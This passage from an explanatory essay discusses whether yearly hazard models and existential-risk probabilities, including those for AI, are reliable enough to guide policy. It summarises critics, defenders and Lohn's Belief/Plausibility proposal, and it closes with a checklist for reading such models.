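A yearly hazard model takes its inputs from several of the ten methods, so it is not one of them itself. It can combine a detailed fault tree for nuclear war with one person's guess about dictatorship, and the final percentage doesn't show the difference.

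### Should anyone use these numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they call these estimates speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They worry that people will trust a guess more when it is written as a percentage.

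Much evidence shows that estimates of catastrophic risk are unreliable. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* cites a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Using a formal model doesn't necessarily make estimates agree. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that influenza research causes a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes, yet they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

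Defenders of these models reply that people still make assumptions when they leave out the numbers. A government that spends nothing on a risk is acting as if the risk were small or impossible to reduce, and others can check that assumption only if it is stated. Arepo's calculators, for example, let users enter their own numbers so that people can argue about the inputs instead of the output.

Baum takes a position between the two. He argues that an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, so an estimate of the risk matters only when it would change a decision. He adds that decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure.

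Others would keep the numbers but give more than one for each outcome. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a die with three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank. The visible sides alone suggest a one in three probability of rolling a star, but any of the three hidden sides could also have a star, so the probability could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. Lohn calls the lower number *Belief*, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the higher number *Plausibility*, what remains possible after subtracting the evidence against it.

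A forecaster who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 25% could have strong evidence and be 75% certain that it won't happen, or could have almost no evidence, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn suggests also asking every forecaster how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers show which yearly hazards should be given a wide range, but they can't replace the hazards, because a simulation still needs a probability to draw from.

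The critics are right about headline figures, which people repeat without the assumptions behind them. Their criticism applies less to a model that people use to compare assumptions. In the previous section, for example, halving the takeover hazard was the best of three improvements under one set of inputs and the worst under another. Two people who disagree about priorities can use that result to see which inputs to argue about, even if neither believes the percentages.

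### A checklist for reading someone else's model

1. **Definitions.** What counts as a catastrophe, a recovery and a permanent loss? Does every event belong to exactly one hazard?
2. **Horizon.** How many years does the model cover, and how many of them lie beyond the last forecast or record behind its rates?
3. **Source of each rate.** Does it come from counted events, a model of the steps involved, a survey or the modeller's own guess? If it comes from a survey, who answered?
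4. **Dependence.** Which hazards share causes, and what happens to the result if they are all independent or all rise and fall together?
5. **Sensitivity table.** How far does the result move when each input goes from its lowest to its highest plausible value, and when the two most important ones change together?
6. **At least two hazard shapes.** Does the conclusion hold both for a constant hazard and for one that falls after a dangerous period, if both give the same risk for the first century?
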